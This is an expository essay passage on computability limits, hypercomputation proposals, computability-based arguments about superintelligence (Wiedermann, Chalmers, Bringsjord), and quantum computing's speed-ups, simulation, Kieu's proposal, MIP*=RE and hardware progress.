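A *closed timelike curve* is a path through spacetime that leads back to its own past. The equations of general relativity have solutions that contain such curves, but nobody knows whether the curves can exist. In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that events around such a curve must be consistent, if necessary through probabilities. If a computer receives a bit from its own future and sends the opposite bit back, neither 0 nor 1 is consistent. But if the bit is 1 with probability one half, its opposite is also 1 with probability one half, which resolves the paradox.

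Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, showed how a computer could exploit this rule to decide whether a program P stops. The computer receives a text from its future and treats it as follows:

- If the text is a correct record of P running and stopping, the computer sends it back unchanged and announces "stops".
- If the text is a correct record of P's first *t* steps and P has not stopped, the computer tosses a coin to decide whether to send back the record of *t* + 1 steps or the record of no steps. It announces "runs forever".
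- If the text is anything else, the computer sends back the record of no steps and announces "runs forever".

Suppose that P runs forever, and let p(t) be the probability that the text records *t* steps. Half of the probability goes back to the start on every trip, so p(0) = 1/2. The record of *t* + 1 steps can come only from the record of *t* steps, so p(t + 1) = p(t)/2. The only consistent probabilities are therefore 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The text certifies that P runs forever, but on average it records only one step.

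Now suppose that P stops. Each trip would move some probability from the unfinished records to the finished one, and none would move back. The situation is consistent only if the finished record already has all of the probability, so the computer is certain to receive it. The computer can receive an unfinished record only if P runs forever, so reading the record once shows whether P stops.

The proposal depends on nature producing the consistent probabilities, however hard they would be to calculate. It also requires that the text have no length limit, because the finished record is as long as P's run. If the text's length is limited to a polynomial in the length of the input, the computer can solve only the problems that an ordinary machine solves with a polynomial amount of memory, all of which are computable. Events might also be consistent for a reason unrelated to the program, such as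 nobody ever switching the computer on.

Aaronson and colleagues also showed that the computer, whether it is classical or quantum, would decide exactly the problems that a Turing machine with a halting oracle can decide. Under a rival theory of closed timelike curves by Seth Lloyd and colleagues, it would decide only computable problems, unless one also lets it disregard runs that never end.

### Davis and Copeland on hypercomputation

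Davis, who titled one of his papers *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, thought the whole subject rested on a triviality. He argued that it is unsurprising for a machine given uncomputable inputs to produce uncomputable outputs, and that no accepted physical theory supplies numbers of infinite precision.

The objection is decisive against Siegelmann's networks as a proposal for a machine, but it is weaker against the black hole and the closed timelike curve. The black hole's mass and rotation can be ordinary fractions, the computer runs an ordinary program, and the traveller's instructions fit on a page, so none of these contains the halting answers. If the device worked, its extra power would come from a spacetime in which one observer can see the whole of another's infinite future. The sound objection is that the universe probably doesn't permit this arrangement, which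 physicists will have to settle.

The philosopher Jack Copeland defends the study of machines beyond the Turing limit, partly on historical grounds. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, he argues that neither Turing nor Church claimed that Turing machines can compute whatever any machine can. He thinks later writers confused that physical claim with the mathematical thesis, and that philosophers of mind then relied on the confusion. He has also written that it would be astonishing if nothing in nature went beyond what a Turing machine can compute.

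Copeland is right that no theorem of Turing's rules out such machines, but his expectation about nature is harder to defend. Most real numbers are uncomputable, so if physical quantities have infinitely many digits, uncomputable ones are everywhere. But a quantity that nobody can read to the 140th digit is no use for answering questions. A hypercomputer has to deliver the answers to a chosen problem on demand, and no known physical process does that. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* reasonably concludes that if the relativistic process turned out to be possible, we would have a new kind of computability and should extend our notion to include it.

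### The arithmetical hierarchy

Other writers have used computability to rank minds. To do this, they need a way to compare uncomputable problems. The standard one in logic is the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which sorts questions by how often they switch between "there is" and "for every" before they reach something a program can check. The variables stand for whole numbers, which can also encode programs and inputs.

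| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | Is there an x that passes the check? | Does this program stop after some number of steps x? |
| Π₁ | Does every x pass the check? | Is this program still running after every number of steps x? |
| Σ₂ | Is there an x such that every y passes the check? | Is there an input x on which this program is still running after every number of steps y? |
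| Π₂ | For every x, is there a y that passes the check? | For every input x, does this program stop after some number of steps y? |

Σ₃ and Π₃ add one more switch, and so on without end. Each level contains problems that appear on no lower level.

The computability layers correspond to classes in the hierarchy. A problem is computable if it is in both Σ₁ and Π₁. A machine with a halting oracle can decide it if it is in both Σ₂ and Π₂. Logicians call that class Δ₂, and a computer on a closed timelike curve can decide exactly the problems in it. Etesi and Németi's traveller can also decide some problems that are in neither Σ₁ nor Π₁, such as whether one given program stops while another runs forever. Two halting answers settle that question, so it belongs to the same layer as the halting problem.

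### Wiedermann's argument against superintelligence

In *A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence* (2012), the Czech computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann tried to place human intelligence in this hierarchy. He was responding to Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that machine intelligence would become trillions of trillions of times more powerful than all of human civilisation. Wiedermann concluded that no such growth in computing power would lead to superintelligence.

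He begins with a model of a mind that takes in one stream of symbols and produces another, without ever having to stop. At any one time the mind is a machine with a finite number of states. When it has learned or evolved beyond what that machine can represent, a larger machine takes over and keeps some of the old states, so information passes from one generation to the next. The *evolving automaton* is the infinite list of these machines, together with a schedule for the handovers. Neither the list nor the schedule has to be something a program could produce.

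Jan van Leeuwen and Wiedermann had proved that evolving automata are exactly as powerful as interactive Turing machines with *advice*, a hint like the one discussed with Siegelmann's networks. With the right advice, such a machine can solve the halting problem. For questions of size *n*, the advice is the longest time that any halting program of that size runs, which is the uncomputable limit from the previous section.

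Wiedermann infers that minds may have more than Turing power. This inference is weak because the extra power comes from allowing any list of machines, even an uncomputable one. A self-improving program must compute its successors, so by Lu's simulation theorem it never exceeds Turing power. Biological evolution has no known source of answers to the halting problem either. In an earlier survey, *Can Cognitive and Intelligent Systems Outperform Turing Machines?*, Wiedermann wrote, citing Davis, that all machines with more than Turing power draw heavily on non-computational elements from outside.

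The 2012 paper also contains a warning that counts against its own inference. Wiedermann observes that a Turing machine can model a bacterium, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that the bacterium has the power of a Turing machine. Similarly, if an evolving automaton can represent everything a mind does, the mind is no more powerful than the automaton but could be less powerful.

Wiedermann's next thesis, which he does not claim to have proved, places human-level intelligence no higher than Σ₂. He draws partly on Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematical insight goes beyond any algorithm and might extend to questions of the Σ₂ form. He also uses a model of someone who keeps changing their mind, the *red–green machine*. This is a Turing machine that never stops and whose states are each coloured green or red. It recognises an input if from some moment on it stays green. This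 criterion has the Σ₂ form: there is a time x such that at every later time y the machine is green. If the machines must also settle on red for every other input, they can decide exactly the problems in Δ₂, which agrees with the limit lemma.

Neither consideration shows much about people. A person who revises an opinion behaves somewhat like a red–green machine, but so does a simple program that never stops. Wiedermann adds, correctly, that mathematicians have answered one question of the Σ₂ form, whether any Turing machine decides halting for every program and every input. The answer is no, but a program that prints "no" also answers correctly, and any single yes-or-no question is computable in this sense. The hierarchy classifies infinite families of questions, so answering one question does not show where a person belongs in it.

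The bound may well be true, but it is extremely loose. Another of Wiedermann's theses is that any finite mind is equivalent to a machine with a finite number of states. He cites an estimate by Lloyd that one kilogram of matter in one litre could store at most about 10^31 bits. A person with a finite brain is therefore less powerful than a Turing machine, which has an infinite tape, and far below Σ₂.

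Wiedermann then argues that brute force can't help, because the advice numbers grow faster than any computable function. For machines with ten conditions and two symbols, a known lower bound is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A computer that doubled its speed every year for a thousand years would still be nowhere near that number. Wiedermann is right that neither exponential growth in computing power nor any other growth that a program could calculate solves the halting problem.

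The conclusion depends on the definition of superintelligence. Wiedermann defines it as the ability to solve problems that the human mind can't solve even in principle. Machines and people face the same limits of computability, so machines will not have that ability unless physics allows computation beyond those limits. He mentions black-hole computers as perhaps the only promising way to achieve this. He grants that future systems will solve the problems that people can solve in principle "substantially faster and more reliably than humans".

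That concession grants most of Kurzweil's argument. "In principle" assumes unlimited time, unlimited paper and no mistakes. Under those conditions, a child who can follow a table of instructions can work through any program, including one that plays perfect chess by examining every possible game. In practice, the best chess programs beat every human player while staying well within the Turing limit. A standard that treats the child, the world champion and the chess program as equals doesn't rank intelligence. Putting everything into the same class is the deepest of the concept's three failures described in the background section.

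### Chalmers's argument and Bringsjord's reply

Chalmers gave Good's idea of an intelligence explosion a more careful form in 2010. He wrote "AI" for machine intelligence of human level, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he placed at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Leaving out the time limits that he attached to each step, his argument is:

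1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision not to build the machines. The second premise assumes that people will create AI by a method they can extend to produce more intelligent systems. Pregnancy, for example, produces human-level intelligence but can't be extended in this way. The third assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system is ten percent more intelligent than its designer, then after 25 generations the latest is more than ten times as intelligent as the first, provided that such a scale makes sense. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries on the article and maintained that each generation creates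 more intelligent systems in turn.

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, objected to Chalmers's argument on grounds of computability. He held that the natural way to make "more intelligent" precise is by the kind of machine involved, and that ordinary computation cannot raise a machine from one kind to a higher one. If AI is a Turing-level machine, then its successors are too, so the increase in intelligence that Chalmers describes never begins. A separate paper, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011), concluded that neither rational argument nor observation supports belief in the Singularity and that believers hold it on faith, but did not claim that the Singularity won't happen.

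Chalmers defines AI++ using the gap in intelligence between people and mice, without mentioning layers of computability. On the ordinary view, a Turing machine could simulate both kinds of brain, yet people are far more intelligent than mice. So a gap of that size can exist within a single layer, and nothing in computability theory rules out another gap above us. Bringsjord's objection succeeds only against someone who expects the machines to become hypercomputers.

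Bringsjord has another argument that avoids this mistake. In *Superminds* (2003), he and Michael Zenzen argued that human minds are hypercomputers. If they are, a Turing-level machine can never match everything that people do, and Chalmers's first premise fails. The reasoning is valid, but few researchers accept the claim about human minds, since people are no better than good software at deciding whether difficult programs stop. Even if the claim were true, machines could still be far better than people at everything computable, including designing chips and writing software.

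An ordinary program could produce a hypercomputer if physics allowed one. The simulation theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to systems whose every part an ordinary computer could imitate. If Etesi and Németi's device were physically possible, the instructions for building it would be a finite text, and a Turing-level machine could print them and direct the construction without computing anything uncomputable.

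Both sceptics therefore start from the true, or at least very plausible, premise that no machine will exceed the Turing limit. To conclude that no machine will exceed humans, they must also assume that humans are already at the limit, or that nothing below the limit counts as greater intelligence. Wiedermann is open about his definition, so his mistake is mainly to present the result as an answer to Kurzweil. Bringsjord's objection works only if Chalmers meant something he didn't say.

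Other objections to Chalmers address his actual premises. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on implausible growth assumptions. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the gains may shrink with every generation and add up to very little, even though every machine remains far below any limit of computability. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the halting problem has no bearing on it.

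### Whether anyone could detect a hypercomputer

If a self-improving AI claimed to have built a device that computes beyond the Turing limit, and the device answered halting questions, no finite test could prove the claim. As the previous section explained, an ordinary program could give any finite list of answers from a table. Davis made the same point against hypercomputation.

By itself this isn't a strong reason to dismiss the idea. No finite test could show that an adding program is right about all whole numbers either, but people trust adding programs because they can inspect how the programs work.

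A finite list of answers can also rule out short programs. A program given the complete list of halting answers for all programs of up to *n* bits could run every program that halts, collect the outputs, and print the first string not among them. No program of up to *n* bits prints that string, so its Kolmogorov complexity is greater than *n*. The list must therefore have a complexity of at least about *n*. A device that gave the whole list correctly could not be an ordinary program much shorter than *n* bits.

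However, a program only slightly longer would be enough. It only needs to store the number of programs on the list that stop. It runs them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. For programs of up to 100 bits, there are about 2.5 × 10^30 answers, and a count of 101 bits determines them all. But this method takes at least as long as the slowest program that stops, which makes it useless in practice. If a small device gave the answers quickly, its speed would be more surprising than the number of correct answers.

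Inspectors could use this by sealing the device off from outside help, measuring how much information it can hold, and asking it randomly chosen questions about much longer programs. A long series of quick, correct answers would make a stored table less and less plausible, but would not rule out a clever ordinary program that happened to be right about the sample.

The inspectors would also have to know the correct answers. If the device answers "stops", they can check by running the program, as long as it stops soon enough for them to see it. If it answers "runs forever", they need a proof. For example, a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one, runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been an open question since the 18th century. If the device gave verdicts on hundreds of open problems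 like this and mathematicians later proved them all correct, the record would be extraordinary, but a very good theorem-proving program could have produced it too, because each proof would show that an ordinary search for proofs could have found the answer.

The best evidence would come from physics. Researchers might have a theory that explains how a process yields uncomputable answers, confirm it in experiments that have nothing to do with halting, and check that the device is built as the theory requires. The traveller at the black hole, for example, would trust the absence of a flash because he trusts general relativity, even if nobody had used the device before. He could still be wrong, because physicists test a theory with finitely many measurements of limited precision, and another theory with only computable consequences might fit the same measurements. The AI's overseers would face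 the same uncertainty, and they would first have to understand the physics well enough to check it without relying on the AI.

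## Quantum computers: faster on some problems, with no new computable functions

Unlike the devices in the previous section, quantum computers exist, and they rely on physics that has passed a century of tests. They are much faster than ordinary computers on a few problems, but they compute the same functions. A self-improving system that switched to quantum hardware would therefore gain speed on those problems without moving to a higher computability layer.

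### Qubits and amplitudes

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A *qubit* is a physical system, such as a trapped ion or a superconducting circuit, with a number called an *amplitude* for each of the two values. If the amplitudes are a and b, a measurement gives 0 with probability a² and 1 with probability b², so a² + b² = 1. (Amplitudes can be complex numbers, but the examples here need only real ones.) After the measurement, the qubit has the measured value and its original amplitudes are lost.

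Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so two ways of reaching the same result can cancel out. Physicists call this *interference*, and quantum speed-ups depend on it.

A set of *n* qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2^*n* strings of *n* bits. Suppose two qubits have amplitude 1/√2 for 00, the same for 11, and zero for 01 and 10. Each qubit alone gives a random result when measured, but the two results always agree. Such qubits are *entangled*, which means that describing each qubit separately does not fully describe the state of the pair.

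*Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) described the first universal quantum computer and gave a small example of what it could do. The task is to find out whether f(0) equals f(1), where f is a function that takes one bit and returns one bit. An ordinary program has to call f twice. In the modern version of Deutsch's method, the quantum computer gives each input the amplitude 1/√2, calls f once, and reverses the sign of the amplitude of any input for which f returns 1. A standard operation then replaces the two amplitudes a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. If f(0) = f(1), the second amplitude is zero and a measurement always gives 0. Otherwise, the first amplitude is zero and the measurement always gives 1.

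Deutsch's original version succeeded only half the time, but it showed when it had failed. He suggested that this could still be useful for predicting the stock market. A program that takes two days to choose tomorrow's investments is worthless, but one that finishes within a day could make money even if it succeeded on only half of all days.

Measuring a quantum computer returns only one string, so the common description of it as trying every answer at once is misleading. In the example, the measurement shows whether the two values agree but gives neither value. A quantum algorithm is useful only if it makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel.

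### Simulating a quantum computer

A quantum program is a finite list of operations called *gates*, each acting on a few qubits. An ordinary computer can store the amplitudes of all 2^*n* strings and recalculate them after each gate by multiplying and adding. This step multiplies the vector of amplitudes by the gate's matrix. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) uses this argument to conclude that quantum computers cannot solve the halting problem either.

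Suppose that for every input, a quantum computer eventually outputs the right yes-or-no answer to some problem with probability at least 2/3. An ordinary program can follow the amplitudes step by step and calculate the probability that the quantum computer has output "yes" so far, and likewise for "no". It prints an answer once that answer's probability passes 0.6. The program has to round the amplitudes, but it can keep as many digits as it needs. It always finishes and is always right, so the problem is computable on an ordinary computer. Deutsch states that his universal quantum computer computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine.

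Lu's simulation theorem therefore also covers a self-improving system that uses quantum processors, even if it redesigns them. *Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) reformulates AIXI, a well-known idealised agent that is uncomputable, in quantum terms, and the resulting agent is still uncomputable.

The argument holds only if the gates' angles are computable. A gate can rotate a qubit's amplitudes by any angle, and one with an uncomputable angle could act as an oracle, like the coin with an uncomputable bias. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) excludes this case by allowing only amplitudes that a program can calculate quickly to any desired precision. This restriction is reasonable because an uncomputable angle has the same problems as the exact weights in Siegelmann's networks.

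The simulation needs an enormous amount of memory. Fifty qubits have 2^50 amplitudes, or about 1.1 × 10^15. At 16 bytes each, they take up 18 petabytes, which is 18 million gigabytes. Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed. Three hundred qubits have about 2 × 10^90 amplitudes, as many as there are rows in the 300-statement truth table in the background section.

A different method needs very little memory. The amplitude of a final string is a sum over all the sequences of intermediate strings, or *paths*, that lead to it. A computer can calculate each path's contribution in turn and add it to a running total. But every gate that splits a string into two doubles the number of paths, so a circuit with 500 such gates may have 2^500 of them. Other methods are much faster on many circuits, but no known method is fast on all of them.

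### Kieu's proposal for Hilbert's tenth problem

In the early 2000s the physicist Tien Kieu claimed that another kind of quantum device could go beyond the Turing limit. His paper *Quantum Algorithm for Hilbert's Tenth Problem* applied it to a question David Hilbert posed in 1900: is there a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution? In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no program can do this. The problem is equivalent to the halting problem. A program that tries all whole numbers in turn will find a solution if there is one and search forever if there isn't.

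Kieu's device has one oscillator for each unknown in the equation. An oscillator can hold 0, 1, 2 or any larger number of units of energy, so the device has infinitely many possible states, unlike a finite set of qubits. Suppose the equation is D = 0, where D is the polynomial. The device is built so that a state with x units in the first oscillator, y in the second and so on has the total energy

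E(x, y, ...) = D(x, y, ...)².

This energy is zero if x, y, ... solve the equation and positive otherwise. So if an experimenter can get the device into its *ground state*, the state of lowest energy, they can count the units in each oscillator and check whether those numbers solve the equation. If they don't, the equation has no whole-number solution.

Kieu proposed reaching the ground state by *adiabatic evolution*. The experimenter starts with a simpler system whose ground state is easy to prepare and slowly changes it into the desired system. If the change is slow enough, the system very probably stays in its ground state. Halving the gap between the two lowest energies roughly quadruples the time required.

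Kieu argued that the time is finite for every equation but accepted that nobody could calculate it in advance for all of them, since an ordinary computer might then solve the problem. The experimenter must therefore find out from the device whether a run was slow enough. Kieu proposed repeating the run many times, recording how often each state appeared, and comparing the frequencies with an ordinary computer's simulation of the device. The simulation includes only finitely many states, and the experimenter adds more until its predictions match the recorded frequencies to within a chosen tolerance. The computer then works out the ground state from the states included.

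This procedure can fail because a match to within a tolerance doesn't show that the simulation has included the right states. Consider the equation

x² − 61(y + 1)² = 1.

Its smallest solution in whole numbers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,979. If the oscillators start with a few units each and the run is too short, the chance of finding over a billion units in one of them is negligible. The simulation and the record could then agree very closely even though both missed the solution. To rule this out, the experimenter would need to know how far to look, which no program can compute.

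The device would also have to be extraordinarily precise. If its coefficient were too high by one part in a quadrillion (61.000000000000061 instead of 61), the true solution would have an energy of almost ten million instead of zero. It would no longer be the ground state, because the state x = 8, y = 0, which is not a solution, has an energy of 4. For other equations, even the smallest solution is far larger, and no fixed level of precision is enough for all of them.

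Soon after the proposal appeared, the mathematician Boris Tsirelson argued in *The quantum algorithm of Kieu does not solve the Hilbert's tenth problem* that the adiabatic method fails for every choice of starting system. He added that assuming the computer can obtain any ground state would amount to giving it an oracle.

Kieu later proposed a simpler test, in which any state that appears in more than half of the runs must be the ground state. He gave a proof for systems with two states in *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem* and argued that the test also works for systems with infinitely many. Warren Smith then published three counterexamples to Kieu's plan. The mathematician Andrew Hodges cited them in his critique, *Can quantum computing solve classically unsolvable problems?*, and Kieu responded in *Reply to Andrew Hodges*. Kieu maintained his claim in *An anatomy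 of a quantum adiabatic algorithm that transcends the Turing computability*, where he complained of an "entrenched but baseless prejudice" against it. In *Hypercomputability of quantum adiabatic processes*, he emphasised that the device's answers are correct only with some probability.

The proposal still fails if the machine is allowed a small chance of error. The 1956 theorem on coin-tossing machines shows that a machine that is right with high probability can decide only problems an ordinary computer can already decide, unless its probabilities are uncomputable.

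Kieu was right that the argument about H and D does not refute him. His reason was that quantum algorithms, with their continuous amplitudes, cannot in general be coded as whole numbers. A simpler explanation is that his device, like any halting oracle, would only determine whether ordinary programs halt. The lack of a contradiction is therefore no evidence that the device would work.

### MIP\* = RE

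A 2020 theorem linking entanglement to the halting problem concerns what a *verifier* with limited time can check by questioning untrusted *provers* with unlimited computing power. It does not show that quantum physics can solve the halting problem.

By questioning a prover, a verifier can check some claims that have no known short written proof. *MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prover who claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of their points would make them identical. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for every such pair. But the verifier can secretly pick one of the networks at random, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which one it was. A prover with unlimited power can always tell if the networks really are different, but can only guess if they are the same apart from the labels, and will be wrong half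 the time. After 20 rounds, a prover making a false claim has less than one chance in a million of having answered every question correctly.

The verifier can compare the answers of two provers who cannot communicate. This lets it check any claim that has a written proof of up to exponential length, even if the proof is far too long to read. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that a verifier can settle this way MIP, for "multi-prover interactive proof".

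In MIP\* the provers may share entangled qubits. They still cannot send each other messages, but they can coordinate their answers better. Suppose the verifier sends each prover a random bit, and each replies with a bit. They win if their replies differ when both received a 1 and agree in all other cases. Without entanglement they can win at most 75 percent of the time, which they can achieve by always replying 0. Sharing entangled qubits lets them win about 85 percent of the time.

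Entanglement makes it easier for dishonest provers to cheat but also lets honest ones pass harder tests, so it was unclear whether it would help the verifier. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) explains that MIP\* could have turned out smaller than MIP, larger, or neither. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) reports that nobody had yet ruled out that MIP\* contained uncomputable problems.

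It does contain them. Ji and colleagues gave an efficient procedure that turns any Turing machine M into a game with one round of questions for two players:

- If M stops, two entangled players can win with certainty.
- If M runs forever, no two players with finitely many entangled qubits can win with probability above one half.

RE is another name for the level Σ₁ of the arithmetical hierarchy, which includes the halting problem.

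The proof begins with a simple series of games. In game *n*, the verifier runs M for *n* steps, and the players win if M stops. Ji and colleagues then showed how to compress such a series, so that the new game *n* tests what the old game 2^*n* tested, with little more work for the verifier. As part of the method, the players generate their own questions from their entangled qubits, and tests catch them if they cheat. After one compression, game *n* covers 2^*n* steps of M. The proof achieves the effect of compressing forever by defining a game in terms of its own compressed version, much as a program can use its own text. The resulting game covers every possible running time.

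No physical machine could use this to decide the halting problem. If the players keep losing, M may run forever, or the players may not be good enough. The verifier could tell these cases apart only by knowing that the players were the best possible, and no experiment establishes that. So the verifier can use the game to confirm only that M stops, which anyone can confirm by running M for long enough.

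The theorem lets a verifier check that M stops with an amount of work that depends on the length of M's description and hardly at all on how long M runs. The previous section mentioned machines with ten conditions that stop only after a number of steps too large to write out in ordinary digits. A verifier could confirm in a reasonable time that one of them stops, but only with the help of provers who had somehow followed the whole run and shared an enormous amount of entanglement. Inspectors of a supposed hypercomputer could in principle use such a game to check its "stops" verdicts without running the programs themselves, but they would still have no general way to check its "runs forever" verdicts.

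The theorem also implies that no program can always determine whether entangled players can win a given game with certainty or at most half the time, even when one of the two is sure to be true. An ordinary computer can calculate how well any particular strategy does, but better strategies may need more and more entangled qubits, and no program can always determine when to stop searching. This reproduces the halting problem rather than providing a way around it.

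### BQP and the limits of what is known about speed

Complexity theorists use three classes of yes-or-no problems to compare quantum and ordinary computers. BPP contains those that an ordinary computer with a source of random bits can solve in polynomial time, with a chance of error of at most 1/3 on every input. Repeating the calculation and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as anyone likes. BQP is the same class for quantum computers. PSPACE contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The classes are related as follows:

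P ⊆ BPP ⊆ BQP ⊆ PSPACE.

BPP lies inside BQP because a quantum computer can produce a random bit by measuring a qubit with equal amplitudes. BQP lies inside PSPACE because an ordinary computer can add up the amplitudes of the quantum computation's paths one by one.

Nobody has proved that any two of these four classes are different. A proof that BQP is larger than BPP would also show that PSPACE is larger than P, which, as Bennett and colleagues point out, is itself a major open problem. So the belief that quantum computers are fundamentally faster is well supported but unproved. It rests on problems for which the best quantum method is far faster than any known ordinary one, and on proofs about computers that consult an oracle. In one such proof, Daniel Simon showed that a quantum computer needs only polynomial time to solve a problem that takes an ordinary one exponential time.

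The relation between BQP and NP is open too. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. A typical example is deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by choosing true or false for each variable. Many design and scheduling problems are in NP, so a quantum computer that solved every NP problem quickly would be very useful. *Theory of quantum computation* reports the conjecture that no quantum computer can do this.

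Bennett and colleagues also proved that polynomial-time quantum programs can't solve any additional problems by calling other such programs as subroutines. A system could therefore nest these programs to any fixed depth and still solve only problems in BQP.

### Factoring and search

The size of a quantum speed-up depends on the problem. In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for factoring whole numbers. The best published methods for ordinary computers take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits, and much of modern cryptography relies on factoring being this hard.

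Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders when powers of 7 are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, and so on, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 respectively with 15. Ordinary arithmetic is enough for every step except finding the pattern's length, which can be astronomically large for a number with hundreds of digits. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a great many powers in superposition, then uses interference to cancel nearly all the results that do not fit that length.

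Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm works even when the problem has no pattern to exploit. Suppose one of 2^*n* boxes contains a prize, and the only way to find it is to look inside. With four boxes, a quantum computer starts with an amplitude of 1/2 for each. It queries all four in superposition, which flips the sign of the winning box's amplitude, making it −1/2. The average of the four amplitudes is now 1/4. The computer then reflects every amplitude about this average, so 1/2 becomes 0 and −1/2 becomes 1. A measurement now finds the prize with certainty, after a single query.

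With more boxes, each round increases the winning amplitude by only a little. Bennett and colleagues give the chances of success after k queries, when k is small compared with 2^(*n*/2):

| | Chance of finding the prize |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search | k/2^*n* |
| Quantum search | about 4k²/2^*n* |

With 2^64 boxes and about a million queries, an ordinary search has roughly one chance in 18 trillion of finding the prize, while a quantum search has about one in four million. For 2^*n* boxes, a quantum search needs about 2^(*n*/2) queries to find the prize reliably, compared with about 2^*n* for an ordinary search.

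Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better. A query can be spread over many boxes, but the squares of its amplitudes still add up to 1, so each query has a total "attention" of 1 to divide among them. After T queries, a typical box has received a share of only T/2^*n*. The proof shows that moving the prize into a box with a total share of m can change the computer's final state by at most about √(T × m). For a typical box this is

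√(T × T/2^*n*) = T/2^(*n*/2).

Unless T is close to 2^(*n*/2), the final state is therefore almost the same with or without a prize in that box, so no measurement can reliably distinguish the two cases.

Suppose an attacker is looking for a 128-bit secret key. Trying every key takes 2^128 steps, or about 10^22 years at a billion steps per second. Grover's algorithm needs about 2^64 steps, or nearly 600 years at the same speed. Its running time grows with the square root of the number of keys, so splitting the search equally among a million quantum computers makes it only a thousand times faster.

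The lower bound applies only when an algorithm can get information solely by looking inside the boxes. An algorithm for an NP problem might also exploit the structure of a formula or a timetable, as Shor's algorithm does with remainders, so the bound does not prove that quantum computers are slow on NP problems.

### Searching for a successor at every generation

Suppose a self-improving system finds each successor by blind search through possible designs, and the search for generation g covers 2^(4g) designs, so each search is 16 times as large as the one before. If the system can run 2^64 steps per search, it reaches generation 16 with ordinary hardware. Grover's algorithm reduces each search to about 2^(2g) steps, so the same number of steps takes the system to generation 32.

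The system gets twice as many generations before it faces the same obstacle. It cannot gain a second speedup this way, because quantum search is already as fast as a blind search can be. If every generation's search were the same size, quantum hardware would shorten each one by the same factor.

Even this gain may be hard to get in practice. The quantum computer has to test the designs itself, in superposition. If the test means training a large AI model and measuring its performance, the entire training run has to take place on error-corrected qubits. Quantum steps are also likely to be much slower than ordinary ones. If each took a million times as long, the quantum search would be faster only if there were more than about a trillion designs.

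Most developers, however, use theory, experience and partial results to decide what to try next, and the lower bound for blind search does not apply to these methods. A quantum computer might speed up some of them by more than a square root, but only with an algorithm that exploits the structure of the design problem. No general algorithm of that kind is known.

### Quantum hardware

Physical qubits make errors far too often for long calculations. *Error correction* spreads one reliable *logical* qubit over many physical ones, so the machine can detect and correct faults without measuring the stored information. This helps only if the physical qubits' error rate is low enough. Otherwise, the extra qubits add more errors than the correction removes.

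In December 2024, Google's researchers published a clear demonstration that a processor had passed this threshold. On their Willow chip, each increase in code size cut the error rate by a factor of about two. The largest code used 101 physical qubits for one logical qubit and had an error rate of about 0.14 percent per cycle. At the same rate of improvement, reaching an error rate of one in a trillion would require about 8,000 physical qubits per logical qubit.

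Breaking current encryption would need a much larger machine. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that fewer than a million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in less than a week. In 2019 he and a colleague had estimated 20 million qubits and eight hours. Most of the reduction came from better algorithms and error correction, so the number of qubits needed can fall even when hardware does not improve.

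Claims that a quantum computer has outperformed every ordinary one have sometimes been short-lived. In 2019 Google reported that a 53-qubit chip had taken 200 seconds to produce random samples that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM replied that two and a half days would be enough, and physicists in China later completed a comparable task in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. In October 2025 Google reported measuring a property of a simulated quantum system about 13,000 times faster than it estimated a leading supercomputer could. This result is more useful than random samples because another quantum computer can repeat the measurement to check it. But the comparison is with the best ordinary method known at the time, so a better ordinary method could reduce the advantage.

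### Quantum machine learning

Machine learning relies heavily on calculations with large tables of numbers, and a quantum computer can encode 2^*n* numbers in the amplitudes of *n* qubits. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations that can be exponentially faster than ordinary methods under certain conditions. However, loading N numbers into a quantum computer generally takes about N steps, which can cancel the advantage. The solution is also a quantum state, so reading out all its amplitudes requires running the algorithm many times.

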